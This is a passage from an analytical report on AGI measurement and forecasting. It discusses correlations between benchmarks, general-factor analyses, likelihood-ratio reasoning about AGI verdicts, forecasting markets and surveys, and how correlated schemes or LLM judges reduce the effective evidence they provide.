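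The highest correlation between two broad measures comes from only seven models. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had the models play 100 games adapted from popular titles. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.94 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score from another organisation. With so few models, a standard approximation puts the 95% range for that correlation at roughly 0.64 to 0.99. The top six models' scores on the games also didn't differ significantly, so their order is uncertain. Ying and colleagues call the result preliminary.

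They also matched six abilities in the games with existing benchmarks, such as planning with a block-stacking test. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.90. The same approximation gives a range of about −0.2 to 0.94 for the lowest. Each pair matches a game score with a benchmark for the same ability, so the correlations can support convergent validity but not discriminant validity. The planning score would also have to correlate less well with, say, the memory benchmark to show that it measures planning in particular.

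### Why the correlations are so high

Part of the agreement between rival schemes comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose two tests measure unrelated abilities, and their scores are uncorrelated among models of the same generation. Old models average 20 points on both tests and new ones average 80, with a standard deviation of 10 within each generation. If a researcher pools equal numbers from the two generations, the correlation is 0.9, solely because the new models are better at both tests.

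Epoch warns that how closely benchmarks agree in its data depends partly on which models they cover. Results for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

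Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tries to remove the effect of release date. For 19 models and five benchmarks, he fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and keeps only how far each model falls above or below the line. Release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing it lowers the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71, so most of the agreement remains.

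Size could explain some of what remains. A developer can usually raise scores on many tests at once by training a larger model on more data with more computing power, and human testing has no equivalent. Kearns argues that the ability scores researchers extract from benchmarks are therefore often stand-ins for size. Removing a trend over time would not correct for this, because two models released in the same month can differ enormously in size.

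Krakauer points to two more causes. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so a model trained on more of it may do better on several tests without being better at the abilities those tests are meant to measure. Developers also optimise for popular benchmarks. A lab that works hard on both a coding test and a science test will improve on both, so the correlation will partly reflect how much effort each lab put into benchmarks.

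Rival AGI schemes could agree for reasons unrelated to what they are meant to measure. Scores on a scheme about learning and a scheme about jobs may have risen together in the past mainly because each new model was bigger and more carefully trained. If developers start to specialise, that correlation will be a poor guide to whether the schemes will keep agreeing.

### One general factor or several abilities

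Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman explained this with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. Researchers often look for one with principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation. In human data, this component typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation.

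Language models show a general factor too. Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose results Kearns describes, analysed 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. One factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. Model size could explain about a quarter of the differences between models on that factor.

They had first tried to sort the tests into the separate abilities of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that grouping didn't fit the data acceptably. This is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who take their ten abilities from the same theory. It doesn't refute their scheme, because they use different tests, and a long-term memory test might well measure a separate ability. But people's abilities may divide in ways that models' abilities don't, so the scheme needs evidence from models as well as from people.

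Krakauer asks whether the general factor has changed over time. He divides models into four periods and calculates the first component's share within each, using tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
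| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models have specialised, with reasoning models diverging from the rest. The 64% figure is very weak evidence. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so even random scores would give a first component of at least a third, and Krakauer says a significance test isn't possible. The newer models may also have been close to the maximum on some of the older tests. As in the example with the leading models, a narrower spread of true scores lowers reliability, which reduces the correlations even if the abilities haven't separated.

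The earlier part of the decline has somewhat better support. When GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is added as a fifth benchmark, the share falls from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer's permutation tests confirm a general factor in both periods, but they don't test whether the drop is larger than chance would produce.

Krakauer also finds that most of the remaining correlations turn negative once he removes the first component, and he interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. But much of the negative correlation may be a mathematical result of removing that component. When five tests contribute almost equally to it, removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average, so each model's remaining scores must sum to about zero. If these vary equally, their average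 correlation must be close to −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24. The correlations between particular pairs of tests are more informative, since competition mathematics and graduate science remain positively correlated (0.59), as do school arithmetic and coding (0.53).

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captures about half of the variation in the data behind its index. That share is much lower than Krakauer's figures, but it depends partly on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component captures about 63% of the variation with four tests and about 51% with forty. Epoch's half and Krakauer's 64% could therefore reflect similar levels of agreement among the tests.

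Epoch also found a second component, of only borderline significance. Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents on a computer and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. Epoch thinks this fits Anthropic's public emphasis on coding agents and takes it as slight evidence that developers' choices shape the pattern.

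It describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. An AGI verdict based on a learning test would carry over quite well to economic work in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would do so only as long as developers kept paying to improve both.

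A useful test would be whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for. Epoch points out that outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model.

Kearns tries to separate size from ability statistically. He assumes that an AI model's size influences its abilities, which in turn determine its test scores, with some error. When he fitted this statistical model to a large public collection of results, the dominant factor that had seemed to track size disappeared. His ability estimates also predicted scores on tests left out of the fit better than a principal-components alternative did. This suggests that a single factor isn't the only good description of the data, although what researchers find depends heavily on their choice of statistical model.

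A single scale has more trouble once people are on it. Many people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single ability score can put people ahead on one and models ahead on the other. Item response theory, which predicts the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty, can allow for several abilities:

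P(correct) = σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *b*)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are two abilities, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are how much the question draws on each, *b* is its difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a probability. Suppose a puzzle uses only the first ability and a science question uses only the second, both with difficulty 0. A person with abilities of 2 and −1 has an 88% chance of solving the puzzle and a 27% chance of answering the science question correctly. For a model with abilities of −1 and 2, the chances are reversed. However, with more axes, different sets of axes may fit the same scores equally well, especially when most models have scores on only a few tests, so analysts need extra assumptions to choose between them.

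The same test may measure different things in people and in models. In Haznitrama and colleagues' small human sample, people averaged about 43% on text versions of abstract puzzles, compared with 81% on picture versions in earlier work. Models generally did better with text. In the box-search game, adding a text description to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text added no information. A picture puzzle that measures reasoning in people may partly measure visual perception in a model, which matters for any scheme that uses human tests.

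### The same ranking with different verdicts

All of these correlations measure how similarly tests rank models, but a placement usually depends on a threshold. Suppose two schemes rank 100 models identically, so their rank correlation is 1, but one passes the top 50% and the other only the top 10%. Their verdicts conflict on the 40 models ranked 11th to 50th. When two rankings are identical, the share of conflicting verdicts equals the difference between the two pass rates.

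The two schemes rank the models in the same order but agree on whether a model passes in only 60% of cases. With those pass rates, they would agree on 50% by chance, so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.2. That is far below the minimum of 0.80 (on a related measure) that Caban proposes for scoring that decides whether a company may deploy a system.

Agreement on how models rank doesn't show how close they are to AGI or to human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Few people would dispute that order, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, while Hendrycks and colleagues would give neither model that label. In Ying and colleagues' study, the games and the Artificial Analysis index ranked models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94. That correlation doesn't reveal that the best model reached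 only 8.5% of the median human score on the games.

Changing how a scheme combines scores can lower every system's result without necessarily changing their ranking much. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the simple average in Hendrycks and colleagues' score with averages that penalise uneven ability, and finds that the same systems score far lower. For three invented ability scores of 90, 90 and 10, the simple average is 63, the geometric mean is 43 and the harmonic mean is 24.5. A system with these scores would pass a threshold of 50 under the simple average but fail it under the other two.

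Conversely, two schemes that measure unrelated things will agree on every verdict if both set their thresholds well above every existing system. Years in which every scheme's verdict was "not AGI" therefore provide little evidence about whether the schemes measure the same thing. Verdicts are more informative when some systems pass and others don't.

### No direct comparison of the schemes

A search found no study that correlated AGI schemes' own placements. The closest comparison is Aguilera Briones's framework, which by design gives no family of definitions an overall score, so it can't show whether the schemes' verdicts rise and fall together.

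Benchmark correlations are only indirect evidence about the schemes. They make it likely that two schemes built from ordinary benchmarks would rank models from different years similarly. They are much less informative about models released close together, about a scheme that measures something benchmarks rarely cover, such as long-term memory, and about where each scheme sets its threshold. A direct study would need to compare models of about the same age and report both the correlation between the schemes' scores and the chance-corrected agreement between their verdicts.

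## How far one verdict should move a forecast

Forecasters mostly care about AGI because of what a system might do, such as take over a kind of work or make scientific discoveries. A scheme's verdict is evidence about those outcomes, but to use it, a forecaster must first name an outcome that could fail to happen even if the verdict is yes. "This system is AGI" doesn't qualify. If AGI means scoring all 100 points on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, a score of 100 makes that statement true by definition, and the forecaster learns nothing about work or discoveries.

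A usable hypothesis specifies the work, the standard, the amount of help allowed and a date. An example is that, within a year of release, the system can complete at least 80% of a random sample of month-long software projects, without human help, to a standard the customers accept.

Researchers already measure outcomes of roughly this kind. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how AI models did on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030. That projection is for work of "minimally sufficient" quality, so a customer with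 higher standards should expect a lower success rate.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a verdict is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(verdict | true) / P(verdict | false)

Suppose a scheme gives a yes to 80% of the systems that can do the software projects and to 20% of those that can't. The ratio for a yes is 80/20, or 4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio:

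new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A forecaster who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4 makes them even, so the new probability is 50%. Equivalently, out of 100 such systems, 20 can do the work and 80 can't. The scheme gives a yes to 16 of the 20 and to 16 of the 80, so half of its 32 yeses are right.

If a stricter scheme gives the same system a no, the estimate falls from 50% to about 31%. This scheme gives a yes to 60% of systems that can do the work and 10% of those that can't, so the ratio for a no is 40/90, or 0.44. A yes would have had a ratio of 6 and raised the estimate to 86%. The no is weaker evidence than the yes because the scheme often gives a no to systems that can do the work.

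This calculation assumes that the two schemes are independent given the outcome. That is, among systems that can do the work, a yes from one scheme doesn't make a yes from the other more likely, and the same holds among systems that can't. Schemes that use the same benchmarks will violate this assumption.

A forecaster's starting probability matters as much as the likelihood ratio. A yes verdict with a ratio of 4 moves one forecaster from 2% to about 8% and another from 50% to 80%, so two forecasters who agree completely about how good a scheme is can still disagree after its verdict.

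### Why nobody knows the error rates

The percentages above are invented, because no one has measured the error rates of any AGI scheme. To measure them, researchers would need many systems with both a placement and a known outcome. There may not yet be any systems that can complete month-long projects, for example, and developers often replace a model before anyone has found out what it could do at work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

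A useful record would pair each dated placement with an outcome defined in advance and checked later. It would have to include systems judged not to be AGI, because otherwise nobody could tell how often the scheme misses a system that can do the work. The people who check the outcomes shouldn't know the placements, since they might grade the same software more generously if they knew it had been called AGI.

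Even a good record would be imprecise for years. Suppose it covers 10 systems that can do the work and 10 that can't, and the scheme gave a yes to 8 of the first group and 2 of the second. The estimated likelihood ratio is 4, but a standard approximation puts the 95% range at about 1.1 to 14. A forecaster who starts at 20% could therefore end up anywhere from 22% to 78% after a yes.

The false-yes rate also depends on which failed systems are in the record. Suppose 100 systems couldn't do the work. 75 were old models that nobody would call AGI, and 25 were recent ones that came close. If the scheme gave a yes to none of the old models and 20 of the recent ones, its overall false-yes rate would be 20%, as in the example. But a new model should be compared with the recent ones, for which the rate is 80%. If the scheme also gives a yes to 80% of systems that succeed, its ratio for new models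 is 1, and a yes should not move the forecast.

Researchers could start with easier outcomes, such as day-long projects, which some systems complete and others don't. This would at least show whether systems placed at a higher level finish more work, though error rates for day-long projects might not apply to month-long ones.

Some critics expect any scheme that relies on benchmarks to produce a high rate of false yeses. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and leave out real-world context, so a model can do well on them and still fail when conditions change slightly. They cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate with key inputs missing but became unstable under small changes to the data. They also argue that different internal processes can produce similar behaviour. For a forecaster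 of finished projects, that difference matters only if it makes the system fail outside the test, and the record of outcomes would show such failures.

### Three discounts

A verdict adds little if the forecaster could have predicted it. Many placements are calculated from published test scores, which forecasters can look up themselves. Suppose a forecaster gives the hypothesis a 20% probability based on a system's scores. Among systems with similar scores, the scheme might give a yes to 95% of those that can do the work and 90% of those that can't. The ratio is then 1.06, and a yes moves the forecast only from 20% to 21%. Using the general ratio of 4 would count the same scores twice. A no would be more informative because it would be a surprise. Its ratio of 0.5 would lower the forecast from 20% to 11%.

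By this standard, the AGI Society's review of GPT-6 Astra should hardly change the estimate of someone who had already read the test results, because it drew on public evidence. Outsiders could learn more from a remark by a company insider such as Brockman, who may have seen systems and results that they haven't.

He also works for the company that makes the system. Someone who gains from declaring AGI will declare it in more of the cases where it hasn't been reached. If a company would declare AGI in 95% of true cases and 60% of false ones, its declaration has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raises a 20% forecast to 28%. The company may not be lying, because people can sincerely prefer the definition that suits them. Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by someone who profits from the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which is suspect even if its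 technical content is fine. The same incentive makes a no from that company much stronger evidence than a yes. At those rates, a no has a likelihood ratio of 0.125 and lowers the forecast from 20% to 3%. If a yes would cost the declarer money, as it can under some contracts, it deserves more weight than usual.

The last discount applies when someone chose the scheme after seeing the results. Suppose five schemes each have the 80% and 20% rates from the first example and make errors independently. If the system can't do the work, the chance that at least one scheme gives a yes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If it can, the chance is almost 100%. So if someone picks a scheme that gives a yes and reports only that one, the ratio is about 1.5 and the forecast rises from 20% to 27%. With ten schemes to choose from, it would rise to 22%. Real schemes share some of their errors, so the effect is probably smaller.

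People judging Astra after its launch could choose from several benchmark results. Besides the model's near-perfect best score on ARC-AGI-3, the AGI Society lists 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think late choices of definition explain many claims that AGI has arrived. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and that some people have since weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or a large share of economically useful work.

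Evaluators can guard against this by naming the scheme and its threshold in advance. Forrester published its definition well before Astra's release, so much of this discount doesn't apply to its positive verdict. Gary Marcus responded to Huang's remark with criteria that he and Miles Brundage had already proposed, under which success on at least eight of ten tasks is strong evidence of generality. That is better than inventing a test for the occasion, but Marcus, a prominent critic of such claims, still chose which of the many existing tests to bring up.

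A forecaster shouldn't apply all three discounts one after another, because they overlap. A company may give more false yeses because it picks its scheme late, in which case counting both would penalise it twice.

### What AGI questions ask

A published AGI forecast, like a verdict, applies only to the event named in its question. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs one question on the first "weakly general" AI system and another on the first "general" one, each with close to 2,000 forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026 (superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records). Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has polled researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its newest results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*,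 come from answers given in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article.

| Question | Event | What settles it | Latest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests, including a video game | A demonstration or the developer's credible statement | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One system passes four harder tests, including robotics | The same, or a committee vote | November 2030 |
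| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | A commercial system beats top professionals at non-physical work | Agreement by most panelists | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, machine intelligence | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Nothing, it is an opinion survey | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Machines can take over every occupation | Nothing, it is an opinion survey | 2098 |

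Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the weak question, requires a single system that can pass a fairly easy kind of Turing test, score at least 90% on puzzles about ambiguous sentences, and reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test. The system must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. According to the text, an ordinary college-educated person could do all of this.

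The game is irrelevant to most uses of AI, but it can determine the forecast. One trader in Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on no because of the game and the requirement for a single unified system. When that market opened, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in October 2025. A year after that date, the Metaculus question was still open, even though AI had improved greatly. A forecaster who took the old median as a prediction about AI in general would have judged it wrong, though the delay might have come from one game that few developers care about.

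Between June and late October 2026, the median for the weak question moved from June 2028 to September 2027. Astra and several other models came out in between, so the change doesn't show how much any one verdict moved forecasters. The range beside the October median starts on 23 September 2026, about a month before the forecast. A past date can be valid because, under the early text, the question resolves as of the day a successful system's abilities first became public, even if the judgement comes later. Some forecasters may think a qualifying system is already out.

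The stronger question replaces the conversation test with a two-hour adversarial one, in which judges try hard to expose the machine and the conversation can include images and audio. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, also requires high scores on a large question-and-answer test and on interview-level programming problems. The system must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware, so a system that could do every office job but couldn't assemble the model would not qualify.

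The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes physical work. To qualify, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition helps explain why the institute's medians are about 20 years later than the median for Metaculus's stronger question. The 2050 figure is also conditional on AGI existing before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 50% chance that AGI will come by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. The same calculation with the experts' other answers gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The year by which they consider AGI more likely than not is therefore later than 2050.

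Strictly, the panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. A panel could agree too soon, or long after a system has met the definition. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report because of confusion over questions like this, which ask people to predict what others will say.

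### The same survey with two wordings

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* shows how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question. The organisers asked some participants when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about the full automation of labour. The median year for a 50% chance was 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second.

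The answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to take over every occupation. The date for occupations should then be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues suggest this is because automating labour takes economic deployment as well as capability. But as Portfolio describes it, the question was when every occupation could be automated, which is about capability alone. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, or an occupation such as "surgeon" may have seemed harder to replace than an abstract "every task".

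In the December 2024 survey, the medians were 2042 and 2098, so the gap had narrowed to 56 years. The organisers still can't fully explain the gap. Only about 10% of invited researchers replied, and the organisers think the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, but neither problem would obviously make one wording produce a much later date than the other.

Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of asking can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. They also find that much disagreement remains after people settle on a definition and look at the same information, so better wording won't produce a consensus.

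Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer poll, a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in early October 2026, in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. That share is far short of the majority that the Forecasting Research Institute's question requires, but the survey's definition is looser and its sample is small.

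### Basis risk and bets on announcements

Basis risk, a term from finance, is the risk that the event named in a question, contract or rule does not match the outcome its users care about. A farmer whose insurance pays out when a distant weather station records too little rain can lose a crop and get nothing, or be paid after a good harvest. AGI questions can fail in the same two ways. A company could automate most software work without anyone running the Montezuma's Revenge test, or a system could pass all four tests and still be of little use.

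Manifold traders have bet on this risk. The market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* depends on whether its creator thinks the system that resolves the stronger Metaculus question deserves to be called AGI. The price implied a 76% chance that it won't, but very little play money was at stake, so the number itself is very weak evidence.

Basis risk is most obvious in markets that pay out when a company says it has AGI. The market listed in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* resolves to yes if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI as the source. In April 2026 it priced an announcement at 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. A similar market, in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, includes any company with enough news coverage. In June it priced an announcement before 2029 at 64%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, by contrast, gave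 about a 20% chance that most of their panel would recognise AGI by 2039. Both the market prices and the experts' forecast could be reasonable, because a company can announce AGI even if most experts disagree.

To get from the price of an announcement to the probability of an outcome, a forecaster needs the error rates again:

P(announcement) = P(announcement | true) × P(true) + P(announcement | false) × P(false)

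If some company would announce AGI in 90% of the cases where a system can do the month-long projects by then, and in 40% of the cases where no system can, the 64% price implies a 48% chance that a system can. If the second figure is 60% instead of 40%, the price implies only a 13% chance. A market that resolves on an announcement by any company is especially exposed to premature announcements. With 20 companies that each have an independent 3% chance of announcing too early, the chance that at least one does is 46%.

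A search found no record of how these markets treated the September 2026 remarks. Neither remark seems enough to resolve the wider market as yes, because its rules require a company to officially announce that it has achieved AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-level" don't count. Huang was talking about another company's model, and Brockman gave a personal opinion in an interview. The OpenAI market is harder to judge because its one-sentence rule doesn't specify whether the president's opinion counts as an announcement by OpenAI. Metaculus asked a narrower question about an earlier model, whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of GPT-5's release that it was AGI, and resolved it as no.

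Developers' statements play a different role in the two main Metaculus questions, which can resolve if a developer credibly states that a system satisfies the listed criteria. Saying "we have AGI" would not be enough, because the statement must cover specific results, such as the system having explored all 24 rooms.

### Questions that forecasters can use

Forecasters can reduce basis risk by asking several concrete questions instead of one about AGI. In the same survey, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to predict the longest METR time horizon by the end of 2026, with 80% success required instead of 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of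 Claude Mythos.

The answers had already proved cautious with more than seven months of the year left. Nobody will get comparable feedback on the 2050 median for decades. Asking enough concrete questions that resolve quickly would show which forecasters are too cautious and by how much, and might justify adjusting their longer-range forecasts somewhat.

Sarma and colleagues suggest outcomes worth asking about, such as whether AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or whether they have largely automated more than half of AI research. People will still disagree about concrete outcomes. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of staff at Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff also expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their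 current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The staff know the technology better but also have a stake in it, so the gap could reflect either. People can at least check the second prediction later in their own jobs.

In both groups in the same survey, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues infer that the groups disagree about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how that would affect jobs. A single question about the year AGI will arrive would not separate these two beliefs.

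Conditional questions deliberately separate AI progress from its effects. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes forecasts that depend on the speed of progress, with the fastest scenarios bringing US economic growth not seen since the Second World War and fewer people in the labour force. Metaculus asks what the world will be like five years after AGI. Its medians include world economic growth of 7.4% a year and a US employment rate of 39.7%, though the range for employment runs from 17.7% to 55.6% and only 28 people had answered. Forecasters will naturally give different answers if some imagine a system that passes the weak question's four tests and others imagine one that outperforms professionals everywhere, so the condition needs to name the scheme that defines AGI.

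A forecaster can use the same method to decide in advance how much a placement should matter. For example, she might give a new model a 30% chance of reaching the Competent level in a named assessment. If it does, she gives it a 45% chance of being able to do the month-long projects, and if it doesn't, 15%. Her overall forecast is then 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 15%, or 24%. A Competent placement would raise it to 45%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.6.

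Because the forecaster wrote down these numbers before the verdict, she can't quietly give it more weight once she knows it. She can also compare her ratio with what happened across many models. If she would give the same forecast after a yes as after a no, she has no reason to wait for the verdict.

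## Combining verdicts that are noisy and related

A forecaster will often have several placements to consider, and they may conflict. Averaging them makes sense only if they are noisy readings of the same construct. If two thermometers in a room read 20 and 22 degrees, 21 is a good estimate. If a thermometer reads 20 and a humidity gauge reads 60, the average of 40 is meaningless, even if both instruments are accurate.

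As in the earlier disputes, an analyst can pool the schemes' verdicts if more and better testing would make the schemes agree. If it wouldn't, readers need the verdicts side by side. For this reason, the six verdicts on one claim in Aguilera Briones's framework should stay separate. They include three noes and one conditional yes, but that three-to-one tally mostly reflects how the author grouped the definitions. Splitting the psychometric family in two could have made it four to one without any new evidence.

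Schemes that measure different things can still provide evidence about the same event. For example, a memory test and a reasoning test may both help predict whether a system can finish month-long software projects. A forecaster can turn each result into a probability that the system will finish the projects and combine those probabilities, even though an average of the two test scores would mean little.

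### The effective number of schemes

Even when pooling is appropriate, counting the schemes that agree overstates the evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* schemes give equally noisy estimates, each with error variance σ², and any two schemes' errors correlate at ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of schemes:

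effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Five schemes with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 5/3.8, or about 1.3, independent schemes. Adding more schemes with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, proved more generally that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

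Five independent yes verdicts, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise a 20% forecast to 99.6%. If the five are related and worth only 1.3 independent verdicts, they would raise it to about 61%, by a rough calculation.

Nobody has measured ρ for AGI schemes, so the 0.7 is invented, but researchers have measured it for language models that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases,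 compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six leading models and five smaller ones was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%) because the smaller models were often wrong. This effective number of judges measures how much independent information a panel contains, so it can be high even when the judges are poor.

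Similarly, a third AGI scheme built from popular benchmarks may add less information than one that follows systems through months of real work, even if the work is harder to score.

### Correlated errors and correlated scores

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between errors, but the benchmark studies described earlier report correlations between scores. Score correlations are high partly because some systems really are better than others, so using one as ρ would treat real differences between systems as shared errors.

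Suppose the systems' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each scheme's error has a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are independent, two schemes' scores will still correlate at 0.80, because both measure the same systems. Five such schemes count as five independent verdicts, but the formula would give 1.2 if someone entered the score correlation instead of the error correlation. If the errors correlate at 0.7, the scores correlate at 0.94. The evidence from five schemes falls by almost three quarters, while the score correlation rises by only 0.14.

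Researchers need to know the right answers to measure the errors themselves. Kohli marked each model's answer as right or wrong before calculating any correlations, and Hossain and colleagues used responses that already had trusted labels. AGI schemes have no answer key. For schemes that claim to predict later outcomes, a record of those outcomes could serve as one, like the record proposed for estimating likelihood ratios.

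### Averaging scores on a common scale

The simplest way to combine schemes is to average their scores, which requires a numerical score from each scheme for the same group of systems. Because schemes may use different scales, such as a percentage and an index, the analyst first subtracts the group's mean on each scheme from the system's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a system scores 70 on a scheme with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and 145 on an index with a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 10. It is 1 standard deviation above the mean on the first and 0.5 on the second, so its combined score is 0.75.

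That number measures the system's position within the group. Adding twenty old, weak models to the group would raise the number even though the system hasn't changed. It also can't show whether the system is AGI, because the conversion discards both schemes' thresholds.

Averaging has a deeper problem when the schemes report levels, because levels are ordinal, meaning that they rank systems without measuring how far apart they are. For example, one scheme might place a system at Competent and another might place it at Exceptional, while both place a rival at Expert. An analyst could number Morris and colleagues' levels in at least three ways that keep the order, two of them based on the percentiles that define the levels.

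| Numbering of Competent, Expert and Exceptional | System with Competent and Exceptional | System with Expert twice | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the list: 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Percentile: 50, 90, 99 | 74.5 | 90 | The system with Expert twice |
| Rarity, as one adult in: 2, 10, 100 | 51 | 10 | The system with Competent and Exceptional |

The verdicts are the same in every row, so the ranking depends entirely on the numbering. With an odd number of schemes, taking the median avoids this dependence. For example, the median of Competent, Competent and Exceptional is Competent under any numbering that keeps the levels in order.

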